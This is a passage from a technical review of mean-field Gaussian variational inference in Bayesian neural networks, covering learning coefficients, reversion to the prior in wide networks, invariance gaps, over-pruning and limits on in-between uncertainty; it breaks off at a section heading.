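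The theorem does not imply that mean-field fits recover $\lambda$ in a network's own weights, and the diagonal valley is a counterexample. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested both kinds of coordinates on a single tanh unit, $w_1\tanh(w_2 x)$, whose true function is zero. In the transformed coordinates the ELBO fell as $-\frac12\log N$, as predicted, but an algorithm that updates one factor at a time in the original weights did not reach the right order. That failure probably comes from the optimisation rather than the factorised family. Since $|\tanh t| \le |t|$, the expected loss is at most $w_1^2w_2^2/6$ for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the ELBO of a factorised fit at the crossing would again fall as about $-\frac12\log N$.

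Under the exact posterior, the expected KL divergence from the truth to the predictive distribution is $\lambda/N$, with the same $\lambda$ as in the evidence. This is because the error equals the expected rise in the negative log evidence from one more observation, and $\lambda\log(N+1) - \lambda\log N \approx \lambda/N$. This relation between prediction error and evidence fails for a variational fit, because fitting $N+1$ observations is not the same as updating the fit to the first $N$ by Bayes' theorem.

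*Variational Bayes Solution of Linear Neural Networks and Its Generalization Performance* (Nakajima and Watanabe, 2007) derives both coefficients for Gaussian mean-field fits of linear networks. The evidence coefficient is never below the exact $\lambda$, but the prediction coefficient can be larger or smaller than the evidence coefficient, depending on the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units and on the rank of the true function. For most models, nobody has derived both. *Variational Approximation Error in Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018) could give only the evidence coefficient for the variational fit it studied.

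In the diagonal valley, the evidence coefficient of the independent fit is 1, twice the exact value, but its prediction coefficient is $1/2$, the same as for the exact posterior. The fit's mean is exact. Its predictive variance is twice the exact value, but this changes the expected test score only by an amount of order $1/N^2$. A good test log-likelihood near the data is therefore weak evidence that either the ELBO or the predictive variance is accurate.

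### Learning the coordinates

If a factorised distribution works well in the right coordinates, one can try to learn those coordinates. Wei and Lau do this with a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one:

1. Draw each coordinate of $\xi$ independently from a generalised gamma distribution on $[0,1]$, with density proportional to $\xi^h e^{-\beta\xi^{2k}}$.
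2. Pass $\xi$ through the invertible network to obtain a full set of weights $w$.
3. Adjust the invertible network to raise the ELBO, with a correction for how much it stretches or compresses volume.

In the experiments, the base distribution is fixed, with $h = k = 1$. The parameter $\beta$ is $N$ for the first coordinate and half the number of weights for the others, so the first coordinate starts with a width of order $1/\sqrt N$. The invertible network consists of affine coupling layers, which shift and rescale some coordinates by amounts computed from the rest.

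Wei and Lau prove that if the coordinate change is exactly right and $m = 1$, the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence stays bounded as $N$ grows. For an independent Gaussian on the diagonal valley, the gap grows as $\frac12\log N$. But finding the exact coordinate change requires far too much computation for a realistic network, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it. The proof also uses coordinates for just one region of the set of perfect weights. One region is enough for the leading term, just as one axis was enough in the crossing example, so the gap can stay bounded even if the approximation misses other branches.

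The experiments used ReLU, linear and tanh networks with one hidden layer and 14 to 560 weights, and the tanh networks were tested with both zero and nonzero true functions. Each comparison between the gamma base and a standard Gaussian base used the same invertible network for both and 30 simulated training sets. With the least flexible invertible networks, the gamma base had clearly higher ELBOs for linear and ReLU models at every width. With the most flexible ones, this advantage shrank, and the Gaussian base was better for some tanh models.

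Predictive results agreed with the ELBO only for the linear models. On ReLU networks, the gamma base did not always predict better, despite its higher ELBO. In one setting with 115 tanh units, the gamma base had the worse ELBO but the better predictions.

The two base distributions differ in initial width as well as shape, so some of the gain may come from the difference in width. The gamma base starts with a width adapted to the sample size, whereas the Gaussian base starts with variance 1 in every coordinate, so all the narrowing must happen in the flow. The experiment also lacks an ordinary independent Gaussian over the weights, because the Gaussian base passes through a flow too. Wei and Lau measured average predictive error, not predictive variance or behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They say the main practical limit is the difficulty of scaling flows to deep networks.

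### What the learning coefficient leaves open

The expansion describes a fixed model as $N$ goes to infinity. At realistic sample sizes the smaller terms matter, and *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that the terms of order $N$, $\log N$, $\log\log N$ and 1 can be comparable in size. In the crossing example with 10,000 observations, $\frac12\log N$ is 4.61 but the exact penalty is 3.44. A network with more weights than observations is even further from the limit.

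The standard theorems also assume that the model contains the true distribution and that the loss is analytic. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) states that the algebraic methods do not apply to ReLU, because it is not differentiable at zero, and analyses ReLU networks separately. Exact learning coefficients are known for only a few families of models. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) added exact formulas for factor analysis, which explains correlated measurements by a few hidden variables.

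The theory describes only the exact posterior, not where an optimiser ends up. Levine calls it an open question whether gradient descent favours the same low-$\lambda$ solutions as the posterior. This uncertainty also applies to a mean-field fit, because an optimiser sets its centre.

Even an exact $\lambda$ would not give the predictive variance at an input. If the tanh unit $w_1\tanh(w_2x)$ is trained only on inputs so close to zero that its output is nearly $w_1w_2x$, it has almost the same posterior as the linear unit $w_1w_2x$, and the same $\lambda$. With suitable noise, this setup is the crossing example. Far from the data, though, the linear unit's predictive variance grows as $x^2$, while the tanh unit's levels off at the variance of $w_1$ because its output approaches $\pm w_1$. At $N = 10{,}000$, the best independent fit makes the tanh unit's predictive variance 1.2 times too large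 near the data and 25 times too small far away.

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ of a trained network by sampling weights around it. The sampler raises the likelihood to the power $1/\log N$, which widens the posterior. To leading order, the average total loss of the samples exceeds the minimum by $\lambda\log N$, so dividing the excess by $\log N$ gives the estimate. To judge a Gaussian fit, researchers can compare this estimate with the fit's KL divergence from the prior, also divided by $\log N$. If the scaled KL divergence is much higher than the estimate, the ELBO is probably loose. This is a rough check, because it ignores the constant terms and depends on how well the sampler explores. It also does not show whether the missing directions affect predictions.

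A second quantity in singular learning theory, the singular fluctuation $\nu$, relates more directly to prediction. Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, gives the expected gap between training and test error as about $2\nu/N$. The estimate of $\nu$ is half the sum of the posterior variances of the training observations' log-likelihoods. Plummer treats this sum as equal to the variance of the total log-likelihood, which is wrong when the individual terms are correlated. For example, when estimating the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, the sum is about 1 but the variance of the total is $1/2$. Even when computed correctly, $\nu$ is a single number for the whole dataset.

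Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, keep the loss at each input separate. They sample weights near a trained network and record how the losses at different inputs vary together. For the image classifier Inception-v1 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the correlations put related categories into groups such as dogs, birds and musical instruments. The variance of the loss at a single input is closer to what a user of the fit needs, but computing it requires the correct label. The samples also cover only the neighbourhood of one trained network.

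## Checking whether a wide network has ignored its data

As a network gets wider, its predictions under the exact weight posterior approach a limit that still follows the data. Under the best mean-field Gaussian posterior, they can instead approach the predictions of the prior. Better optimisation cannot fix this reversion to the prior, because the reverted fit has the highest ELBO. In linear regression, spreading the same information over more weights returned only the predictive variance to its prior value, but in a neural network the predictive mean can revert as well.

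### Why the optimum goes back to the prior

Coker and colleagues use standard Gaussian priors with the usual $1/\sqrt M$ scaling, where $M$ is the width of a layer. As $M$ grows, the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process, meaning that the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The exact posterior approaches that process updated on the data, but they prove that the optimal mean-field Gaussian posterior approaches the process without the update. The theorem covers networks of any depth and any fixed dataset, if the noise is Gaussian with constant variance and the activation is odd and Lipschitz (its slope is bounded). Tanh and linear units qualify, as do sigmoid units, which are odd apart from a constant. An output offset can still learn the average demand.

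The proof first bounds the KL divergence from the prior. The prior is itself a mean-field Gaussian, with a KL term of zero, so the optimum $q^*$ must have an ELBO at least as high:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p) \le \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)] \le \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{v(x_n) + y_n^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $v(x_n)$ is the prior variance of the output. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) states the bound in the form of the last expression, which assumes the best case, a fit that matches every observation exactly. For the electricity network, suppose demand has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The prior variance of a tanh network's output is at most 1, so the KL divergence at the optimum is at most $100 \times 2/0.2 = 1{,}000$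 nats, whether the network has 50 hidden units or 50 million.

A bounded KL divergence spread over many weights can hardly move the function. With one input and one hidden layer, independence lets the expectation factor:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f_w(x)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}[a_m]\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u_m x + b_m)\big].$$

If the incoming weight $u_m$ and the offset $b_m$ have mean zero, positive and negative activations cancel because $\phi$ is odd, and the unit contributes nothing. With a slope of at most 1, nonzero means can raise the average activation by no more than $|\mathbb{E}[u_m]x + \mathbb{E}[b_m]|$. The KL term charges half the square of every mean, and it follows that

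$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f_w(x)]\big| \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\,\sqrt{\frac{1+x^2}{M}}.$$

A similar but longer argument shows that the variance also reverts to the prior's. With Gaussian noise, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the mean and variance at the training inputs. As both approach the prior's, the improvement in fit that could offset a KL divergence vanishes, so the divergence also goes to zero. For logistic and Student's t likelihoods, Coker and colleagues prove only that the mean and variance revert.

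The bounds are far too loose to show the width at which a network starts to ignore its data. For the electricity network, they guarantee a predictive mean within 0.1 of zero at $x = 1$ only above 200 million hidden units. But on a dataset of two observations, with targets of $-1$ and $+1$, the fitted mean was already within about 0.01 of the prior mean at widths above 1,000. With $L$ hidden layers, the guarantee requires $N^{L+1}/M$ to go to zero, so for two hidden layers the width $M$ must grow faster than the cube of the sample size $N$. It is an open question whether deeper networks actually revert to the prior more slowly or the proof only becomes weaker.

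### What happens as the width increases

Coker and colleagues trained tanh networks of different widths on several synthetic datasets and two small real datasets about concrete strength and concrete slump. As width increased, the predictive mean moved towards the prior's and the test error rose. An earlier version of this work, *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021), used widths from 125 to 32,000 on a two-point dataset, a noisy sine wave and 27 Olympic marathon paces. The mean approached zero, and the variance moved towards the prior's but was still far from it at the largest width. Starting from pretrained means or very small variances made little difference, which suggests that initialization did not cause this behaviour.

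A linear network shows the whole process without optimisation error. Zhang and Randrianarisoa give the equations for its optimal mean-field posterior, which have a simple solution when there is one input. With 100 observations, noise variance 0.1, a standardised input and a least-squares slope of 1, the slope of the predictive mean is $1 - \sqrt{M}/1000 - 1/1000$. As $M$ grows, the slope falls to zero and stays there.

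| Width $M$ | Slope of the predictive mean | Predictive variance at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.899 | 0.841 |
| 250,000 | 0.499 | 0.993 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Exact posterior, wide limit | 0.999 | 0.001 |

At 10,000 units, the mean looks reasonable, but the variance is more than 800 times too large. The variance passes half its prior value at about 1,700 units, but the slope doesn't until about 250,000.

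The mean and the variance revert to the prior for different reasons. The exact posterior of a linear network stores the slope in tiny covariances between weights. Independent Gaussians lack these covariances, so they must represent the slope through nonzero means. This adds the least KL divergence from the prior when a single unit represents the whole slope, but even then a slope of 1 adds $\sqrt M$ nats. The improvement in fit from the slope does not grow with width, so above some width the added divergence exceeds it. The excess variance comes from the other $M-1$ units, whose weights return to the prior as each unit's share of the output shrinks.

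In this calculation the variance reverts long before the mean, but in Coker and colleagues' 2021 experiments the mean seemed to revert first. Those experiments used nonlinear networks and compared raw distances, which depend on the scales of the two quantities. Neither order is reliable, so checking one quantity does not replace checking the other.

### ReLU networks

The cancellation in the proof fails for ReLU, whose average activation under the prior is positive. Coker and colleagues build a counterexample by leaving every weight at the prior except the output weights, which get mean $1/\sqrt M$ and keep their standard deviation of 1. This costs $M \times \frac{1}{2M} = \frac12$ nat at any width, and the predictive mean becomes the average activation. With one input and unit priors, that is

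$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(ux+b)] = \sqrt{\frac{1+x^2}{2\pi}},$$

which rises from 0.40 at $x=0$ to 1.26 at $x=\pm 3$. A wide ReLU network can therefore still learn a curve of this shape, such as electricity demand that is high on both cold and hot days. It cannot represent a trend in the same cheap way, because the curve takes equal values at $x$ and $-x$.

At a width of about four million, a ReLU network fitted the dataset built for the counterexample but stayed close to the prior on the two-point dataset. On the other datasets, wider ReLU networks always fitted worse, but only some seemed to be approaching the prior. The theorem no longer applies when tanh is replaced with ReLU, but wide networks can still underfit.

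Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove reversion to the prior for ReLU networks and for classification with cross-entropy loss. But they divide the output by $M$, whereas Coker and colleagues divide by $\sqrt M$. Dividing by $M$ makes the prior itself concentrate on a single function as the network widens, so the exact posterior would also ignore a fixed dataset. The reversion they prove is therefore due more to the scaling than to the use of independent Gaussians.

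### The invariance gap

Kurle and colleagues trace reversion to weight changes that leave the likelihood alone. They compare two posteriors with the same parameters:

1. Approximate the likelihood by a product of independent Gaussians, one per weight, and multiply by the prior. This gives an ordinary mean-field posterior, $q_0$.
2. Average the same product over every weight change that leaves the true likelihood unchanged, and then multiply by the prior. This gives a symmetry-aware posterior, $q_{\text{mix}}$.

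If the weight changes preserve volume and are compatible with the prior, as permutations and the shifts below are, networks drawn from $q_0$ and $q_{\text{mix}}$ fit the data equally well on average. Their ELBOs then differ only in the KL term:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q_{\text{mix}}) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,q_{\text{mix}}).$$

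This difference is the invariance gap. (The paper's equation has the two ELBOs in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) The mean-field objective penalises the gap even though the gap doesn't affect predictions. The gap is zero when $q_0$ equals $q_{\text{mix}}$, as happens when the approximate likelihood is flat and both equal the prior. An optimiser can therefore shrink the gap by widening the approximate likelihood, which discards information from the data.

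The linear model with $P$ duplicate weights gives exact numbers. The symmetry-aware posterior keeps the prior variance for shifts in the $P-1$ directions that leave the sum of the weights unchanged, while $q_0$ multiplies it by some factor $r$ in every direction. The gap is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_0\,\|\,q_{\text{mix}}) = \frac{P-1}{2}\,(r - 1 - \log r).$$

With the data's total precision again fixed at 100, correct predictions require $r = 1/101$. The best independent fit instead has $r = P/(P+100)$, which approaches 1 as $P$ grows.

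| Weights $P$ | Gap with correct predictions (nats) | Gap at the best independent fit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 27 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 179 | 9.6 |
| 1,024 | 1,854 | 2.2 |

If the observations have a mean square of 1, the bound on the KL divergence is 100 nats. With about 55 or more weights, a mean-field posterior that predicts correctly would exceed that bound, so it cannot be the optimum. In Kurle and colleagues' parameterisation, the best variances for the approximate likelihood are $P\sigma^2/N$ for the symmetry-aware posterior and $P^2\sigma^2/N$ for the mean-field one. The prior variance grows only in proportion to $P$, so at large $P$ the mean-field likelihood is nearly flat compared with the prior.

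The linear model keeps its exact mean throughout, so this gap explains the variance but not the loss of the mean. The gap also depends on the network's width and on how far the fit is from the prior, so a higher ELBO for a narrower network or a different prior may reflect only a smaller gap. Ober reports that researchers have found the mean-field ELBO too loose for choosing the prior's scale.

### Corrections for layered networks

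Kurle and colleagues found that $q_0$ makes correct predictions once its parameters come from the symmetry-aware objective, so only the objective has to change, not the family. In a layered network, shifting a unit's incoming weights at right angles to the previous layer's activations for a given input doesn't change the unit's value at that input. But different inputs produce different activations, so few shifts work for the whole dataset. Kurle and colleagues sketch a layer-by-layer scheme but report no efficient procedure for layered networks, and none for the full gap seems to have appeared since. Later work deals with one symmetry, removes symmetries from the network, or reweights the objective.

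*Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) removes symmetries by fixing some of the weights, so that hidden units stop being interchangeable. Mean-field fits improved as the scheme removed more symmetry, but the tests covered only fully connected networks on two regression problems. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) made image classifiers asymmetric, and they trained faster and reached a lower training loss. Fully connected Bayesian networks of depth 16 did not train without the change. Those experiments used a Gaussian with a diagonal plus low-rank covariance, so they are indirect evidence about independent Gaussians. Both methods also change the model, and therefore the exact posterior that the fit should approximate.

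Reweighting the KL term is the same as tempering. Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that in wide linear networks, the temperature $T$ must fall as $1/\sqrt M$ to recover the right mean but as $1/M$ to recover the right variance, so no schedule of this form restores both. At the $1/M$ rate, the mean overshoots to the least-squares prediction, which was 2.05 in their simulation with 40 noisy observations, compared with an exact posterior mean of 1.03. Huix and colleagues recommend a factor proportional to the number of observations divided by the number of hidden units. They add that the resulting distribution does not concentrate as observations accumulate, so its spread is not Bayesian uncertainty in the usual sense.

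### Settling between permuted copies

Permutations create separate peaks rather than continuous valleys, and a single Gaussian fitted to nearby peaks can settle between them. Gelberg and colleagues fitted one to an equal mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians, starting the fit on one of them. When the centres were less than about 5 standard deviations apart, the fitted Gaussian settled midway between them, with a larger variance than either. Only beyond that distance did it fit just one peak. Fitting one peak is the usual expectation, and it would be harmless because all the copies predict alike.

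Equivalent peaks can easily be this close. Swapping two hidden units moves the weight vector by $\sqrt2$ times the distance between the two units' weights, so swapping similar units gives a nearby copy. A wide network nearly always has a pair of similar units. Gelberg and colleagues prove that as width grows, the distance to the nearest copy shrinks relative to the length of the whole weight vector. But that length also grows with width, so the theorem does not show that the copies get closer in standard deviations, the measure that determines where the Gaussian settles.

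The harm depends on what the network computes at the midpoint between equivalent weight settings. Replacing two nearly identical units with their average changes the function little. But $\alpha|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-\alpha x)$ can be represented by the weights $(\alpha, -\alpha)$ or $(-\alpha, \alpha)$, and their midpoint gives the zero function. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the mean-field fit had a test error of 0.18, compared with 0.12 after a correction for the symmetry, although the standard deviations across runs were 0.19 and 0.16.

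The correction replaces $q$ with its average over all permuted copies, $q^G$. Both give the same predictions, and only the training objective differs:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q^G) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + I(g; w).$$

The mutual information $I(g;w)$ measures how well the permutation $g$ can be identified from a weight vector $w$ drawn from $q^G$. It equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^G)$, so it is the invariance gap for permutations. When the permuted copies of $q$ do not overlap, it is at its maximum, $\log M!$, and has no effect on training, but when they do overlap, raising it pushes the units' distributions apart.

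Summing over all $M!$ copies is impossible, so Gelberg and colleagues estimate the term from $K-1$ random permutations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy at a width of 30 rose from 95.43% to 95.55% with $K=20$. At a width of 5, the gain was about 0.03 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

The estimator is probably part of the reason this gain is small. Its value cannot exceed $\log K$, which is 3.0 nats for $K=20$, while the true term can reach $\log 30!$, or 74.7 nats. A random permutation of 30 units moves nearly all of them and usually produces weights far from the original ones. The overlaps that matter come from exchanging a few similar units. Gelberg and colleagues suggest sampling nearby permutations more often but did not test this. They found that the estimate became noisier in larger models.

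Averaging the parameters of two separately trained Gaussian posteriors deliberately places a Gaussian between two solutions, and the result predicts poorly. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, did this for ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10 without first matching their units. At 32 times the standard width, the network at the averaged means kept much of its accuracy. But sampling weights around those means lowered accuracy by about 54 percentage points more than sampling around either original posterior's means. Averaging weakens each layer's output but not the noise in its weights, so the noise energy is about four times larger relative to the signal.

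### Over-pruning

A network can also underfit because training switches off most of its hidden units. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted a network with 50 tanh units and a mean-field posterior to Boston house prices. In 39 of the units, the output weight had a narrow distribution around zero and the distribution of every incoming weight had returned to the prior. As training went on, the objective kept improving while the likelihood of the averaged predictions got worse, even on the training data.

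Silencing a unit adds little to the KL term, because the unit's incoming weights can stay at the prior, where they add nothing. Narrowing one output weight to a tenth of its prior standard deviation adds 1.8 nats. Keeping the unit active with its 14 incoming weights (13 inputs and an offset) at that precision would add another 25 nats.

Over-pruning and reversion to the prior are closely related. Suppose the output weights have prior variance $1/M$, and consider a unit whose output weight has mean zero and whose incoming weights sit at the prior. The best variance for its output weight is

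$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M + N\,\overline{h^2}/\sigma^2},$$

where $\overline{h^2}$ is the unit's average squared activation. For the electricity network with noise variance 0.1 and $\overline{h^2} = 0.4$, the second term in the denominator is 400. With 50 such units, the variance of each output weight falls to a ninth of its prior value, and together they add 0.04 to the predictive variance. With 50,000 units, each output weight keeps over 99% of its prior variance and the total is 0.40, nearly the full prior variance. At small widths, then, training mostly silences the unused units, and at large widths it leaves their noise in the predictions.

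Whether pruning is a fault depends on the purpose. Blundell and colleagues removed 98% of the weights from a digit classifier and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%, so pruning is useful for anyone who wants a small network. Trippe and Turner regard pruning as a shortcoming, and their best evidence is a simulation in which all 50 units were needed. They drew a network from the prior, generated data from it and started the fit at the true weights. Training still switched off many units, especially when there were few observations, and the fitted functions were reduced to a few steps. With five observations, the exact posterior would leave most output weights uncertain, but the fitted posterior was concentrated tightly around zero for these weights and so understated epistemic uncertainty.

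It is less clear how much this pruning reduces predictive accuracy. Trippe and Turner compared the mean-field fit with one whose standard deviations were fixed, which cannot prune in this way. On six regression datasets, the fixed version was clearly better only on yacht hydrodynamics, with a test log-likelihood of $-0.70$ against $-1.00$. On house prices the difference was within the error bars, and on concrete strength the mean-field fit was slightly better.

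### Reading a width sweep

A width sweep fits the same data at several widths, for example 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 units, with a few random seeds each. The prior over functions must stay the same across widths, which requires dividing each hidden layer's sum by $\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the width, or shrinking the prior variances to match. At each width, one compares the predictive mean and variance at the training inputs with those of networks drawn from the prior.

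Two calculations help distinguish a bad objective from bad optimisation. The first compares the fit's ELBO with the prior's, which equals the prior's expected log-likelihood because its KL term is zero. If the fit's ELBO is lower, or its KL divergence exceeds the bound given earlier, the optimiser has not found the optimum. If neither is true but the predictive mean is still flat, the second calculation is to refit with the KL term multiplied by 0.1. If the new mean follows the data, the KL penalty caused the flattening.

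| Failure | Predictions as width grows | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full reversion to the prior | Mean flattens; variance near the data rises to the prior's | All means near 0, all standard deviations near the prior's; total KL falls towards 0 |
| Reversion of the variance only | Mean still fits; variance near the data rises to the prior's | A few units have nonzero means, the rest sit at the prior |
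| Over-pruning | Mean has few bends and gains none; training fit stalls | Many output weights are narrow around 0, with incoming weights at the prior |
| Settling between permuted copies | Sampled networks fit worse than the best single network | Active units with similar means and overlapping, widened distributions |
| Spread unaffected by the data | Accuracy looks normal | Training on the KL term alone gives the same standard deviations |

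Expected calibration error is a poor test of whether a wide network has ignored its data. When Huix and colleagues increased the weight on the KL term, accuracy fell but the calibration error was low, because a network that has learned little is also unconfident. Accuracy can be misleading too. Ryum and Kang's wide classifiers were nearly as accurate with sampled weights as at their means. But in two control runs at 16 times the standard width, the median standard deviations were within 0.1% of those from updates that used only the KL term. They had grown from a starting value of 0.01 to about 0.026, while the prior's was 0.1. The spread of those posteriors therefore depended on the starting value, the learning rate and the length of training, and almost not at all on the images.

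## Judging uncertainty between clusters of data and the effect of depth

Suppose the electricity dataset contains only cold days and hot days. Many demand curves fit both clusters but differ at mild temperatures, so the predictive variance should be low at the clusters and rise between them. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) call this rise in-between uncertainty and use it to test approximate posteriors.

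The independent fit of the quadratic underestimates the variance between the training points at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. At $x = 0$, the exact predictive variance is 0.50, about 50 times its value at the training points. The independent fit gives 0.005, which is 100 times too small and lower than its own value of 0.015 at the training points. Low variance between clusters can be correct, as it is for a straight line, where even the exact predictive variance is lowest there. An approximation should therefore be compared with exact inference in the same model.

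### Removing the middle of a dataset

Test sets usually come from random splits, so their points rarely fall in gaps in the training data. Foong and colleagues sorted each of nine UCI regression datasets by one feature, held out the middle third for testing, and repeated this for every feature. The table gives average test log-likelihoods on two of the datasets for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

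| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385 |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

Linearised Laplace keeps all the covariances of the Laplace approximation and treats the network as linear in its weights. On random splits, the mean-field fit does about as well as linearised Laplace. On the naval gap splits, however, the mean-field fit's score corresponds to typical errors of about 28 predicted standard deviations, and a second hidden layer raises that score only to −206. On the other seven datasets, the two methods score about equally even on gap splits. A good score on those splits may therefore only mean that the held-out region resembles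 the rest of the data.

### Why the weights must vary together

A single ReLU unit illustrates the problem with independent weights. Suppose the network computes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c)$, and the data fix its output at 0 for $x=-1$ and at 1 for $x=1$. Two settings that fit are a kink at $c=-1$ with $a=0.5$ and a kink at $c=0$ with $a=1$. If each has probability one half, the prediction at $x=0$ is 0.5 or 0 with equal probability.

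| Input | Standard deviation, $a$ and $c$ linked | Standard deviation, $a$ and $c$ independent |
|---|---|---|
| $x=-1$ (data) | 0 | 0 |
| $x=0$ (gap) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| $x=1$ (data) | 0 | 0.54 |

When the kink moves, the slope must change to match. If the two vary independently, the uncertainty spreads into the data at $x=1$, where it is larger than in the gap. As with a split neuron, a mean-field fit either has this error or narrows both distributions, which here removes the uncertainty in the gap. Foong and colleagues make the same argument with two hidden units.

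### The limit for one hidden layer

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Take a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and any mean-field Gaussian distribution over its weights. Let the input $r$ lie on the segment between inputs $p$ and $q$, and let one of these conditions hold:

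- The segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$.
- The segment crosses the plane $x_d = 0$ at a right angle for some feature $d$, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$.

Then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(r)\big) \le \mathrm{Var}\big(f(p)\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(q)\big).$$

If the standard deviation is 10 megawatts at both $p$ and $q$, it can be at most 14 at $r$. This limit holds for any network width, prior, objective or optimiser.

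The proof applies the law of total variance, first holding the incoming weights fixed. With $h_m(x)$ for the output of hidden unit $m$, $a_m$ for its output weight and $b$ for the output offset,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_m \mathrm{Var}(a_m)\, h_m(x)^2\Big] + \mathrm{Var}(b) + \sum_m \mathbb{E}[a_m]^2\, \mathrm{Var}\big(h_m(x)\big).$$

For fixed incoming weights, $h_m(x)^2$ is zero on one side of the kink and a parabola on the other, so it is convex. The first sum is therefore convex, so between $p$ and $q$ it cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. The last sum need not be convex, but along the covered segments, $\mathrm{Var}(h_m)$ grows with distance from the origin or plane on the side where the unit's average input rises, and it is at least as large there as at the mirror-image point. Each unit's variance at $r$ is thus no larger than its variance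 at one of the two ends, and adding these bounds gives the theorem. Correlated weights would add covariance terms between units, and negative terms could lower the variance at the clusters without lowering it in the gap.

With one input, the theorem only requires zero to lie between the clusters. If the cold days end at 5 degrees and the hot days start at 25, the theorem does not apply to the raw temperatures. Subtracting 15 moves the edges of the gap to −10 and 10, and the theorem then covers the whole gap. With several inputs, every feature that changes along the segment must pass through zero at the same point. Foong and colleagues also plotted the variance between random clusters in five dimensions, along lines the theorem does not cover, and again found too little uncertainty in the gaps.

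Their appendix states a more general version, in which each output weight may depend on the incoming weights, but that version is false. In the one-unit example, if $c$ has a narrow Gaussian distribution around 0 and $a = 1/(1-c)$, the prediction stays almost exactly fixed at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ but varies at $x=0$. The proof treats the mean output weight as a constant, which is correct for fully independent weights, so the theorem above still holds. Linking each unit's output weight to its own offset is therefore enough to avoid the theorem's limit.

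Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) point out in *Liberty or Depth* that the theorem becomes weak in high dimensions. Its bound for a point inside a box is the sum of the variances at all the corners, and a 10-dimensional box has 1,024 corners. The bound along a single line is just as tight in any dimension, but high-dimensional data seldom lie at both ends of such a line. For a classifier, the theorem limits the variance of each raw class score but not of the decision.

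The theorem is also specific to ReLU. The tanh results above show a similar failure, but bell-shaped units can behave differently. A unit that responds only inside the gap can vary without changing the predictions at either cluster, so independent weights are enough to represent uncertainty in the gap.

### What two hidden layers can represent

With two hidden ReLU layers and enough units, the limit disappears. Foong and colleagues prove that a mean-field Gaussian distribution can then come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean function $g$ and any continuous, non-negative variance function $h$ on a closed and bounded region. Their construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer:

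1. Use the first hidden layer, with nearly fixed weights, to compute the inputs to both units.
2. Make the first unit output $g(x)$, shifted upwards so that it is never negative. Give it an output weight of almost exactly 1, and undo the shift with the output offset.
3. Make the second unit output $\sqrt{h(x)}$, and give its output weight mean 0 and variance 1.

The second unit outputs the desired standard deviation, which is 10 megawatts at the clusters and 80 in the gap. All the uncertainty comes from one random weight, so each sampled curve is $g(x)$ plus a random multiple of $\sqrt{h(x)}$, and that multiple is the same at every input. The sampled curves have the right variance at each temperature, but they don't capture the different ways plausible demand curves bend.

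Farquhar and colleagues extend the result from means and variances to the whole predictive distribution at each input. In their construction, the first layer passes on the inputs and one Gaussian random number, and the rest of the network turns that number into a draw from the desired distribution. Their theorem is about probability densities, but the proof shows only that the cumulative distributions are close, which does not imply that the densities are close.

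### What the ELBO favours

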